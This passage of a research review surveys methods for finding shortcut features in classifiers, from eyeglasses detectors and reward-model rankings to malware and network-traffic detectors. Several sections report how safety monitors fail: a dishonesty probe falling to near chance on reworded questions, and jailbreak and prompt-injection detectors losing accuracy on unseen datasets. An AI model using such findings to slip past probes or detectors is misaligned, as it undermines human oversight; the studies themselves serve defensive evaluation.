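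This differs from a test with a list of allowed transformations because the altered image doesn't have to keep its true class. A person has to decide which classifiers should react together. The second classifier may also be misleading. If a cow classifier and a chicken classifier both react to beaches, their outputs will change together for that reason alone.

### A generator with a relevance check

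In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) added an explicit check of whether each change is relevant to the class. Their method, DETECT, uses the image generator StyleGAN. Thousands of internal numbers, called channels, control the pictures it makes, and many of them affect mainly one visible property, such as the shape of the eyebrows or the lighting.

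DETECT generates a face and calculates which channels would most affect the classifier's score. It changes these one at a time, each in the direction that should lower the score, and keeps those with a large effect. Let *F*<sub>t</sub> be the classifier's raw score for the target class, *x* the original image and *x*′ the altered one. In the main experiment, a channel counted as influential if

$$|F_t(x')-F_t(x)|>0.4\,|F_t(x)|.$$

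DETECT then gives a vision-language model the original picture, the altered one and a map of their differences, and uses it to check whether the property that defines the class has changed. For an eyeglasses classifier, the model checks whether the change affects the glasses. If the model finds no such change, DETECT records the influence as spurious. The threshold applies to the score, so DETECT can record a spurious influence even when the predicted class stays the same.

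DETECT changes whatever the generator can vary, one channel at a time, and then uses a vision-language model to judge whether each change is relevant to the class. A transformation set would settle those decisions in advance. DETECT's approach resembles expert review, with the model in place of the expert. Nobody has to think of a feature such as eyebrow height beforehand, but the result depends on the model's judgement. Chen and colleagues compared several vision-language models with human annotators and found that judging relevance was harder for the models than relabelling altered images.

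They applied DETECT to two classifiers that detect eyeglasses almost perfectly. One was ResNet50, an image network that they trained in full on the celebrity faces. The other was SWAG, for which they kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only a new final part. They chose SWAG because other researchers had reported that it resists spurious features.

| | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on eyeglasses | 99.70% | 99.17% |
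| Influential changes judged relevant | 329 | 55 |
| Influential changes judged spurious | 86 | 113 |
| Share of influential channels judged relevant | 65% | 41% |

ResNet50 reacted to properties such as eyebrow height, clothing and frame style, while SWAG reacted more to face width, lighting and exposure. The 0.5-point difference in accuracy did not reveal this contrast. Chen and colleagues suspect that SWAG relied more on incidental cues because most of the network could not adapt to the task.

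The channel shares are less reliable than the other figures. For SWAG, the relevant and spurious channels add up to 95, but the analysis covered only 60, so some seem to have counted as both, perhaps because they changed different things in different faces. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the generator can't separate visual properties perfectly. If a channel meant to alter the eyebrows also alters the glasses, a drop in the score may be justified.

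A rival method that groups heatmaps of the classifier's attention did not show whether the classifier used the right evidence or the eyebrows, because the heatmaps kept highlighting the area around the glasses, which contains both. Singla and Feizi had the same difficulty with the cougar and the wires. Altered images resolved the ambiguity in both cases.

To repair the classifier, Chen and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet50 on a mixture of 80% original and 20% generated images. Its accuracy on held-out generated images rose from 93.5% to 100%, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 99.7%. The held-out images came from the same round of generation as the training ones, so a new search against the repaired classifier would have been a harder test.

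### Rewording the input to a language model

It is hard to alter text without changing its meaning. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem for reward models, which score a language model's answers. Developers use these scores to train the language model to give better answers. If the reward model relies on a shortcut, this training can teach the language model to exploit it.

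The benchmark contains prompts with a better answer *y*<sub>w</sub> and a worse answer *y*<sub>l</sub>. Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of change, including paraphrases, typing errors and added quotation marks. Quotation marks could reasonably lower the score of an answer, so they did not require the scores to stay the same. They required only the ranking to survive. If *r* is the score, *x* the prompt, and a tilde marks the altered version, then

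$$r(x,y_w)>r(x,y_l)\ \Longleftrightarrow\ r(\tilde x,\tilde y_w)>r(\tilde x,\tilde y_l).$$

When a change makes both answers equally ugly, the better one should still win.

In the original benchmark's mathematics problems, every correct solution put the final answer in a box, and every wrong one put it under a heading marked "Answer". A reward model could therefore use the format as a shortcut to pick the correct solution. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case.

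They also trained a reward model with an extra penalty for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently. The table gives the share of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Type of prompt | Standard, original | Standard, altered | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
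| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The paraphrase-trained model lost less accuracy in every category, even under changes it had not trained on, but its accuracy was also lower before the changes. On safety prompts, it was less accurate than the standard model both before and after the changes, so its smaller loss was not an improvement. Wu and colleagues did not search for changes that would fool a particular model, and they expect that such a search would reduce accuracy further.

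Rewording can also test classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of its text. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examines a simple classifier meant to detect dishonesty in models trained to give false answers. On the original questions, its area under the ROC curve was at least 0.9997. The researchers then reworded 106 held-out questions by replacing words, changing the sentence structure, or translating them into another language and back. The area fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, little better than guessing, because the classifier had learned mostly how the training questions were phrased.

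Other recent tests found little effect. *PersistBench* (2026), which measures how often language models misuse what they remember about a user, reworded 50 samples to check that the failures did not depend on particular words. With the new wording, the rate at which memories leaked into unrelated topics went from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 70% to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro.

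*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a more carefully checked null result. Its questions ask whether to protect a living being or an object first. One language model reworded 285 questions, and two others rejected any version that changed a relevant detail. The four models under test showed no statistically reliable shift on the remaining 262.

Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, because some may go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the share of questions a model gets right in every wording, as well as its average accuracy across wordings. The choice of wordings matters as much as the choice of names did in source code. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a language model to write rewordings that keep a question's meaning but lead other models to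 wrong answers. Larger models were generally less likely to fail on a single rewording, but with five rewordings tried per question, even they failed on some questions they had first answered correctly.

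## The case for finding shortcuts without such a list

A search through allowed transformations can only test features that someone thought to vary. Some researchers therefore look for shortcuts in the data instead of listing harmless changes in advance. A feature that predicts the class well in one collection but badly in another probably doesn't define the class, and researchers can find it by comparing the collections, without suspecting it beforehand.

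### Comparing data sources

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so a network can classify the animals by the colour of the landscape. It then fails on cows at the beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and cows appear on grass 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which suggests that it comes from where people took the photographs.

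To see how training can use this difference, suppose each country supplies the same number of photographs, half of them of cows. Camels appear on grass 20% of the time in the first country and 10% in the second. Many pictures are blurred, so the animal's shape indicates the right class only 75% of the time in both countries. Across all the photographs, the background indicates the right class 85% of the time, so ordinary training favours it.

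A model that used only the background would give every grassy picture an 85% chance of showing a cow. That is too high for the first country, where the true figure is 80%, and too low for the second, where it is 90%. A model that used only the shape would be 75% confident and right 75% of the time in both countries. Invariant risk minimisation penalises the first kind of mismatch. Its practical version chooses the model Φ that minimises

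$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^{e}(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^{e}(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^{2}\Big],$$

where *e* is an environment (here, a country) and *R*<sup>e</sup> is the average loss there. The number *w* multiplies the model's output and stays fixed at 1. The second term measures how much the loss would change if *w* moved slightly. For the background model, a smaller *w* would reduce the loss in the first country and a larger one would reduce it in the second, so the model pays a penalty in both. The shape model pays none. The setting λ determines how much the penalty counts.

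This works only if the sources differ. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that developers usually shuffle their data before splitting it, which destroys the evidence about what varies between sources.

Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, use a classifier's mistakes to find its shortcuts. They train a classifier on one environment and run it on another. If it relies on the background, the camels it gets right will mostly stand in deserts and the camels it gets wrong will mostly stand on grass, so comparing the two groups reveals the background as the unstable feature. They then apply this to a related task with only one source of data, such as telling sheep from antelopes. They group the new pictures by the unstable feature and train a classifier to do well in every group. Across 12 such transfers, the new classifier's accuracy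 was within 0.3 percentage points of that of a model with direct access to the unstable features.

Even a single dataset may contain texts that have a cue but not the label it suggests. *UNMASK* uses such exceptions in the training data to screen each suspect cue. If the classifier predicts the suggested label more often on these texts than on texts without the cue, the cue goes on to further testing. This screen can't check a cue that always accompanies its label, because there are no exceptions.

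Invariant risk minimisation has a mixed record. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that it can miss the stable predictor even with infinitely many training environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests on language tasks. In those tests, the method had no consistent advantage when the environments occurred naturally, as genres of text do, but did better when researchers built the environments to differ in a known bias.

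Grunenwald and colleagues also used constructed environments in their own experiments. In one design, they inserted words that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. Across all nine combinations of three text collections and three ways of producing a shortcut, invariant risk minimisation was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training when the shortcut reversed, but 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate when the shortcut still worked. On biographies where the link between gender and profession reversed in the test, average accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. However, the researchers already knew which shortcut the environments had to expose, so the results don't show that ordinary collections will differ in the right way to expose an unknown one.

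### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used existing datasets as the environments. The classifiers detect malicious prompts to language models, including direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email).

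Fomin combined 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so any feature that identified one of those datasets also indicated the class. A classifier could learn, for instance, that text formatted like a company email is harmless.

Standard cross-validation splits the pooled prompts, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all but one dataset, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for classifiers that read the internal activity of four language models.

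| Language model | Cross-validation | Leaving out one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The gap also appeared on a dataset that contained both classes. Half of its samples were malicious, and the classifier's accuracy was 94.5% when it had trained on other samples from that dataset and 69.1% when it had not.

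A separate classifier used the same kind of internal activity to identify which dataset a prompt came from, with 96.6% accuracy against 5.6% for guessing. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) reports a similar result for breast X-rays, where a model separated three collections almost perfectly even though all the images had been preprocessed identically.

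To find the features responsible, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a language model's internal activity as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number stands for one concept. A simple classifier gives feature *j* the weight *w*<sub>j</sub> when it trains on everything, and the weight *w*<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> when dataset *i* is missing. The feature's coefficient retention is

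$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 with all the datasets to 0.2 without one of them, its retention is 0.1. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama (28%), and 22 of 50 were for Gemma (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, the share would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

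Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a simple check of how well each feature separated the classes would not have flagged them. One kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was missing. The main attraction of this approach is that it flagged these features without anyone needing to know what they meant.

A flagged feature is not necessarily a shortcut, however. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a good sign of that attack will lose its weight when that dataset is left out of training. Poor performance on a left-out dataset can come from too little relevant training data as well as from shortcuts. When Fomin left out both datasets of direct harmful requests together, instead of one at a time, the share of those requests that the classifier caught fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

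Removing the 14 flagged features changed the area under the curve by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the flagged features cause the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed to close it. One of them removed the 16 directions in the internal activity that best identified the datasets. This lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions barely changed it. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify an attack, so removing it makes attacks harder to identify.

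### Ranking the fields of encrypted traffic

Comparing whole datasets reveals a problem without always revealing which feature to blame. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, start from individual features instead. They studied classifiers that identify which app, VPN activity or malware family produced a stream of encrypted network traffic. The contents are unreadable, so the classifiers depend heavily on details such as packet headers and timing. Their tool, BiasSeeker, needs no classifier at all. It extracts every field from the packets, discards trivial ones, and ranks the rest by adjusted mutual information with the label:

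$$\mathrm{AMI}(X,Y)=\frac{I(X;Y)-\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X),H(Y)\}-\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}.$$

Here *I* measures how much knowing the field *X* reduces uncertainty about the label *Y*, and *H* is the uncertainty in each by itself. We subtract the amount expected by chance because a field with thousands of different values can seem informative by accident. A score near 0 means the field is no more informative than expected by chance, and a score of 1 means the field and the label determine each other.

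People then sort the top-ranked fields into three groups, each with its own check:

| Group | Examples | Check or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fields that give away the label | Network addresses, ports, server names | Remove them |
| Fields whose absolute values identify a session | Timestamps, sequence numbers | Replace values with differences and see whether the link to the label weakens |
| Low-level fields with little relevance to the task | Window size, checksums | Compare their distributions in different networks |

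In the last check, the team compared traffic from the same apps on a fast, stable network and on a slow one that lost packets. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 2.36 for window size, the amount of data a device is ready to receive, but only 0.06 for the length of the data in a packet.

The ranking covered 19 public datasets, and the team tested masking fields on six. Replacing addresses and ports with zeros lowered accuracy on all six, most of all for ransomware families, where the main model's accuracy fell from 39.1% to 28.7%. The team reports that removing server names also lowers accuracy consistently, but in their figures the main model improved slightly on three datasets when zeros replaced the names. A fall in accuracy also shows only that the model used a field, not that using it was a mistake.

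Ranking fields one at a time can also miss shortcuts. A field's link with the label can be real but too weak to put it near the top of the list, and two fields can predict the label together when neither does alone. Both cases are problems for Wang and colleagues' argument that any shortcut must have some statistical link with the label and should therefore rank high. Their tool shortens the list from hundreds of fields to a few, but they acknowledge that the final decision still requires human inspection, so people judge the remaining fields one by one, as in expert review.

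### Destroying the class information

In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove that labelled samples from a single setting are not enough to identify the right features. For any learning algorithm, they construct a group of settings where some predictor is 90% accurate in every setting, but the algorithm, trained in one of them, does no better than chance in another. The proof uses two groups of settings that require opposite rules but share an identical dataset. Nothing in that dataset indicates which group it came from, so whatever rule the algorithm learns from it must fail in one of the groups.

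Without a list of changes that preserve the class, the missing knowledge has to come from another source, such as multiple environments. Puli and colleagues do the opposite of preserving the class: they destroy the features that define it, a step they call semantic corruption, and train a model on what remains. If that model still predicts the label better than chance, it must be using other features.

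One task is to separate waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 90% of each kind appear against the matching background, and the test data reverses this relationship. Cutting each picture into small squares and shuffling them destroys the shape of the wings and feet, but patches of water still look like water. A model trained on the shuffled pictures therefore learns the background.

The next step is to train the real classifier on intact pictures, with weights that cancel what the first model learned. A picture *x* with label *y* gets the weight

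$$\frac{p(y)}{p\big(y\mid T(x)\big)},$$

where *T*(*x*) is the shuffled picture. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and the first model recognises backgrounds perfectly. A waterbird on water then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Out of 100 waterbirds, the 90 on water and the 10 on land now each count for 50, so the background no longer predicts the bird.

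They used the same method to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Most training images of enlarged hearts came from one collection and most images of healthy hearts from another. In the test set, the two collections were swapped. The table gives test accuracy.

| Training method | Birds | Enlarged hearts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0% | 65.3% |
| Weights from shuffled pictures | 86.9% | 77.0% |
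| Weights from pictures with the centre blocked out | 86.9% | 78.7% |
| Weights from pictures with added random noise | 82.0% | 69.0% |
| Weights from the true background or hospital | 87.2% | 81.7% |

The method used no information about backgrounds or hospitals, yet on the birds it nearly matched training that did. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends a related check for whole benchmarks, which is to train a model on only the non-visual part of a visual test to find questions it can learn to answer without the picture.

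But someone had to know what to destroy. Blocking out the centre of an X-ray works because the heart is there, and shuffling works for birds because much of what distinguishes them is their overall shape. If a small beak were decisive, it could survive the shuffling intact, so the first model would learn to use it and the weighting would then lead the real classifier to ignore it. Shuffling can also destroy the shortcut itself. If dogs often appear beside cows, it destroys the dog as well as the cow, so the first model can't learn that shortcut. Puli and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest choosing the corruption by its performance on validation data.

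This knowledge is sometimes easier to supply than a list of harmless changes. A doctor can point to the heart without knowing how hospitals' scanners differ. It is probably harder to supply for malware, because removing everything malicious from a report would require knowing every entry that contributes to the harm.

### Shortcuts that every dataset shares

Comparing environments can't expose a shortcut that works equally well in all of them. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) tested how common this is in question answering. The researchers trained models on datasets that others had used as outside tests for models trained on SQuAD, a standard collection. With two exceptions, these models relied on SQuAD's known shortcuts at least as much as a SQuAD-trained model did. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that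 a shortcut in chest X-rays may also work on images from outside hospitals. Fomin notes that leaving out one dataset understates the problem when the datasets share methods.

A transformation set can expose shortcuts that comparing existing datasets would miss, as long as it covers the features involved. If every dataset contains the same malware family, and that family always leaves the same file name, the name will look stable across datasets. Renaming the file exposes the shortcut. This matters most in security, because an attacker can make a change that no existing dataset contains.

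The two approaches can also work together. An analyst listing what can vary in network traffic might not think of window size. Once a comparison of two networks shows how much window size changes, the analyst can decide whether changing it leaves the class intact. If it does, the analyst can add window size to the list and use a search to test whether a particular classifier depends on it.

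## The case that some features should not be ignored

Comparing datasets and listing allowed transformations both aim to find features that a classifier should ignore. Some researchers object that a few of those features are worth using. A feature can be informative about the class even if changing it leaves the class intact. In Feder and colleagues' hospital example, a note's style has no effect on the patient's diagnosis but still helps to predict it.

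*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) informally defines a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. Counterfactual invariance is the requirement that changing this thing should leave the prediction alone, as in Feder and colleagues' equation for a classifier that ignores writing style. The true class *y* can have the same property. If *Z* is the irrelevant attribute and *X*(*z*) is the sample as it would have been with *Z* at the value *z*, then

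$$y\big(X(z)\big)=y\big(X(z')\big)\quad\text{for all } z,\,z'.$$

This doesn't rule out that *Z* is informative, meaning that for some values

$$P(Y=y\mid Z=z)\neq P(Y=y).$$

If a transformation set is valid, the class doesn't depend on *Z*, and the method requires that the prediction not depend on *Z* either. But if *Z* is informative, a classifier that meets this requirement ignores useful evidence. The requirement is still common. Chen and colleagues, who tested eyeglasses detectors on altered faces, call it a foundational principle of robust and fair machine learning.

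### Is every single-word cue spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, go further than counterfactual invariance. They argue that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Film reviews that contain "amazing" are mostly positive, but the word can also appear in a negation, a metaphor or a sarcastic remark, and a competent reader judges the whole sentence. With two equally common labels, their condition for every word *i* is

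$$P(y=1\mid x_i=1)=0.5,$$

where *x*<sub>i</sub> = 1 means that the word is present. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

Real datasets depart from it, partly because of how people produce them. In Gardner and colleagues' simplified model, a person draws examples from a balanced source. Whenever word *i* turns up with a negative label, the person rejects the example with probability *r*<sub>i</sub> and draws another. The share of positive examples among those with the word becomes

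$$P(y=1\mid x_i=1)=\frac{1}{2-r_i}.$$

If half the reviews containing "amazing" are positive and people reject half of the negative ones, two thirds of those left are positive. Collecting more data in the same way makes this imbalance easier to detect but doesn't correct it.

Models pick up these imbalances. For each label in a large collection of sentence pairs, Gardner and colleagues chose the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to it and the 50 with the weakest, then gave a trained model each word on its own. The model's average probability for the label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the strongly linked words. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the model might treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

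They also concede that the link between "amazing" and praise helps someone who only wants to classify film reviews accurately. It becomes a fault when the goal is to build a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment.

### Pizza, sushi and "wasn't"

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this definition puts very different words in the same category. His example is an artificial set of restaurant reviews, each with a dish, a linking verb and a description, such as "the pizza was delicious". The verb and the description alone determine the sentiment. A number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly the dish goes with it:

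| Review | Probability | With α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza, positive | (1 + α)/4 | 45% |
| Pizza, negative | (1 − α)/4 | 5% |
| Sushi, positive | (1 − α)/4 | 5% |
| Sushi, negative | (1 + α)/4 | 45% |

Half the reviews are about pizza, and 90% of those (0.45/0.50) are positive. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any review doesn't change its sentiment, so the label is counterfactually invariant to the dish, even though the dish is informative about the label.

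A classifier that can label the sentence correctly from its other words gains nothing from the dish. But if the description is a slang word absent from the training data, predicting from the dish is right 90% of the time, while a classifier that must ignore the dish is right only half the time. Predicting from the dish would be right only 10% of the time in a city where people prefer sushi and α is −0.8.

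Negation produces the opposite combination. Suppose the reviews are split evenly among four phrases, with "was great" and "wasn't disappointing" in the positive reviews and "was disappointing" and "wasn't great" in the negative ones. "Wasn't" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, and so does "great", so neither word alone predicts the sentiment. But changing either one always reverses it.

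That exact balance is unrealistic, because people negate less often than they make plain statements. If only 10% of the reviews of each kind contain a negation, "great" becomes a good sign of a positive review while "wasn't" remains uninformative:

| Word | Share of negated reviews | Positive reviews among those with the word | Effect of changing the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza" (α = 0.8) | Any | 90% | None |
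| "great" | 10% | 90% | Reverses the sentiment |
| "great" | 50% | 50% | Reverses the sentiment |
| "wasn't" | 10% or 50% | 50% | Reverses the sentiment |

"Pizza" and "great" can therefore have the same correlation with the label, although only "great" helps make a review positive. Because counting words and labels can't distinguish the two, Eisenstein concludes that people must apply knowledge of the subject. It is easy to imagine diners who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine reviewers who routinely use "amazing" as an insult. He expects the frequencies of words and topics to change between settings much more than the meanings of words do.

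Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that removing every correlation would leave nothing to learn. Their toy training set contains "very good" and "not bad" as positive texts, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative ones. Each word appears equally often in both classes, but a model can still memorise pairs of words, and would then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would require adding examples that contradict the originals, which would destroy the rule the model was supposed to learn.

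Schwartz and Stanovsky also defend some correlations as useful defaults. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about the situation can reasonably assume that the recipient is happy. A model trained on data with equal numbers of happy and unhappy recipients would not learn this default. They suggest that models should sometimes decline to answer or ask for more context, which would avoid some of the mistakes that defaults cause without removing the model's knowledge of what is usual.

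### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

The difference between "pizza" and "wasn't" matters for training as well as for definitions. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are necessary for it but not sufficient. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant. The word "not" is often necessary, because a reader can't tell what the sentence claims without it, but it doesn't determine the label on its own.

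They measure this with two probabilities. Let *Y*(*X*<sub>i</sub> = *x*<sub>i</sub>) be the label that an example would have if feature *i* had the value *x*<sub>i</sub>. With the rest of the text held fixed, the probability of necessity is

$$\mathrm{PN}=P\big(Y(X_i\neq x_i)\neq y\ \big|\ X_i=x_i,\ Y=y\big),$$

the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is

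$$\mathrm{PS}=P\big(Y(X_i=x_i)=y\ \big|\ X_i\neq x_i,\ Y\neq y\big),$$

the chance that inserting the feature into an example with a different label would produce the label *y*. A director's name scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues call any feature with low sufficiency spurious, so their use of the word covers "not", although its link with the label comes partly from what the sentence means.

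Both probabilities depend on context. The title "Titanic" is normally irrelevant to whether a review is positive, but it matters in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

They tested the distinction on pairs of sentences, where a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Their irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks they added mostly to one class. Their necessary feature was word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", but "The teacher paid the doctor" has less overlap and doesn't follow. High overlap is not sufficient, because "The doctor paid the actor" uses only words from the first sentence and doesn't follow from it.

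For each feature, the team then repeatedly removed from the model's internal activity whatever a simple classifier could use to detect it. Accuracy barely changed when they removed information about exclamation marks, but it dropped sharply when they removed information about word overlap, as one would expect if the model combines overlap with other information to answer correctly.

A classifier trained to ignore a necessary feature will make errors. Suppose someone mistakenly lists "replace 'not' with 'also'" as a change that leaves the class intact. "The film was not good" then becomes "The film was also good" and keeps its negative label for retraining. A classifier that gives both sentences the same label must get one of them wrong. In Eisenstein's reviews with balanced negation and α at 0, a classifier that ignores the verb can't be right more than half the time.

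Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated the same error with images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They made small changes to images that led human labellers to assign a different class. Some classifiers provably keep their prediction under changes this small, so they were guaranteed to miss the change of class. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made classifiers less accurate on these images.

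A necessary feature is also harder to test, because changing it is supposed to change the prediction. A test can instead keep the feature and change its surroundings, but that introduces new features. Joshi and colleagues tested a model on two sets of sentence pairs in which the sentences shared many words but the second did not follow from the first. The model was right on 93.6% of one set and 56.2% of the other, which contained more difficult grammar, so the apparent size of the shortcut depended on what else the test had changed.

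### Features that matter a little

Many features are neither irrelevant nor decisive. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, discuss film reviews that contain a score such as "8/10". The score helps when the text is ambiguous and misleads when a reviewer praises one aspect of a film but dislikes the whole. They argue that a model should give the score as much influence as it really has on the label. Let *T* be 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, let *X* be the rest of the text, and let τ be the feature's estimated effect on the label. Their penalty for a model *f* is proportional to

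$$\big(f(X,1)-f(X,0)-\tau\big)^2.$$

Setting τ to zero turns this into an invariance requirement. The paper recommends that setting when fairness requires a model to ignore an informative feature.

In one experiment, the score in a review agreed with the review's sentiment about 90% of the time. An ordinary classifier was 89.0% accurate overall, but only 5.8% accurate on negative reviews with high scores. Deleting the scores raised accuracy on those reviews to 79.4% but lowered overall accuracy to 78.7%. Judging by the accuracy in each group of reviews, deleting the scores would improve overall accuracy only if the share of reviews with misleading scores rose from about a tenth to about a quarter.

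That calculation assumes that nobody writes misleading scores on purpose. In security, an opponent may change a feature precisely because a detector uses it.

### The zip tools' secret marker

*Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical case in which a detector that examines files without running them cannot distinguish some harmless zip tools from ransomware. The tools' developers agree to include a secret pattern in their code that has no effect on what the programs do. The pattern then identifies harmless programs perfectly, until a malware author discovers and copies it or the developers stop using it.

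Adding the pattern to ransomware is an allowed transformation because the program remains ransomware. A detector that relies on the pattern fails the test even while nobody has copied the pattern and the detector classifies every real program correctly.

Wang and colleagues explain how robustness can reduce accuracy. They connect two samples if an allowed transformation turns one into the other. A classifier is robust on a connected group exactly when it gives every sample in the group the same label. Adding a transformation to the list can join two groups, and if they had different most likely labels, a robust classifier must now be wrong about one of them. For example, if 60 zip tools have the pattern and 40 otherwise identical ransomware programs lack it, the best possible accuracy is 100% for a detector that may use the pattern and 60% for one that may not.

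Requiring complete invariance can even reduce accuracy more than an attacker could. Suppose 2% of samples can turn into either of two other kinds, each 49% of the total, but neither of those kinds can turn into anything else. All three kinds have different correct labels. A completely invariant classifier must give them all the same label, so it is at most 49% accurate. One that labels both large groups correctly is right on 98% of samples under any attack, and fails the invariance test only on the remaining 2%.

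### When discarding evidence pays

Whether to keep using the secret pattern depends on how many malware authors have copied it and how much a mistake costs. Take the same 60 zip tools and 40 ransomware programs, and let *c* be the share of the ransomware that has the copied pattern. A detector that trusts the pattern misses 40*c* ransomware programs. A detector that ignores it could flag all 100 programs, which means 60 false alarms and no misses. If a miss costs *k* times as much as a false alarm, ignoring the pattern is cheaper when

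$$40\,c\,k>60,\qquad\text{or}\qquad c>\frac{1.5}{k}.$$

When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, discarding the pattern is never worthwhile, because *c* can't exceed 1. When a miss is ten times as bad, discarding the pattern becomes worthwhile if more than 15% of the ransomware has it. Before anyone has copied the pattern, discarding it only adds false alarms.

But *c* isn't fixed, since copying is worthwhile only if detectors reward it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this problem in economics, with examples such as borrowers who adjust their behaviour to improve a credit score. A decision-maker wants to estimate a person's true quality η but sees only

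$$x=\eta+m\beta\gamma,$$

where β is the weight the decision-maker gives to *x*, γ is the person's ability to game the system, and *m* is how easy *x* is to manipulate. The more the decision depends on *x*, the more people distort it. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best policy gives *x* less weight than the data would seem to justify, even after people have adapted.

A simple case shows by how much. If η and γ are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, and the decision-maker corrects for the averages, the expected squared error is

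$$(1-\beta)^2+m^2\beta^4.$$

| Policy, with *m* = 1 | Weight β | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Trust *x* fully | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refit until the weight matches the data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Ignore *x* | 0 | 1.00 |

Ignoring the evidence is as bad here as trusting it fully. If manipulation is ten times as easy (*m* = 10), the best weight falls to 0.16 and the error is 0.77, so ignoring *x* adds much less error. This favours invariance to features that an opponent can change with almost no effort, such as file names, and a reduced weight for features that are hard to fake. But the model measures average error, so a security team that fears a single disastrous miss has reason to give copyable evidence less weight than the formula gives.

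Gimenez and colleagues automate the stricter policy for malware detectors. Besides selecting features by hand, they use altered samples to train a layer that keeps only the features an attacker can't exploit.

### Whether a correct list avoids the problem

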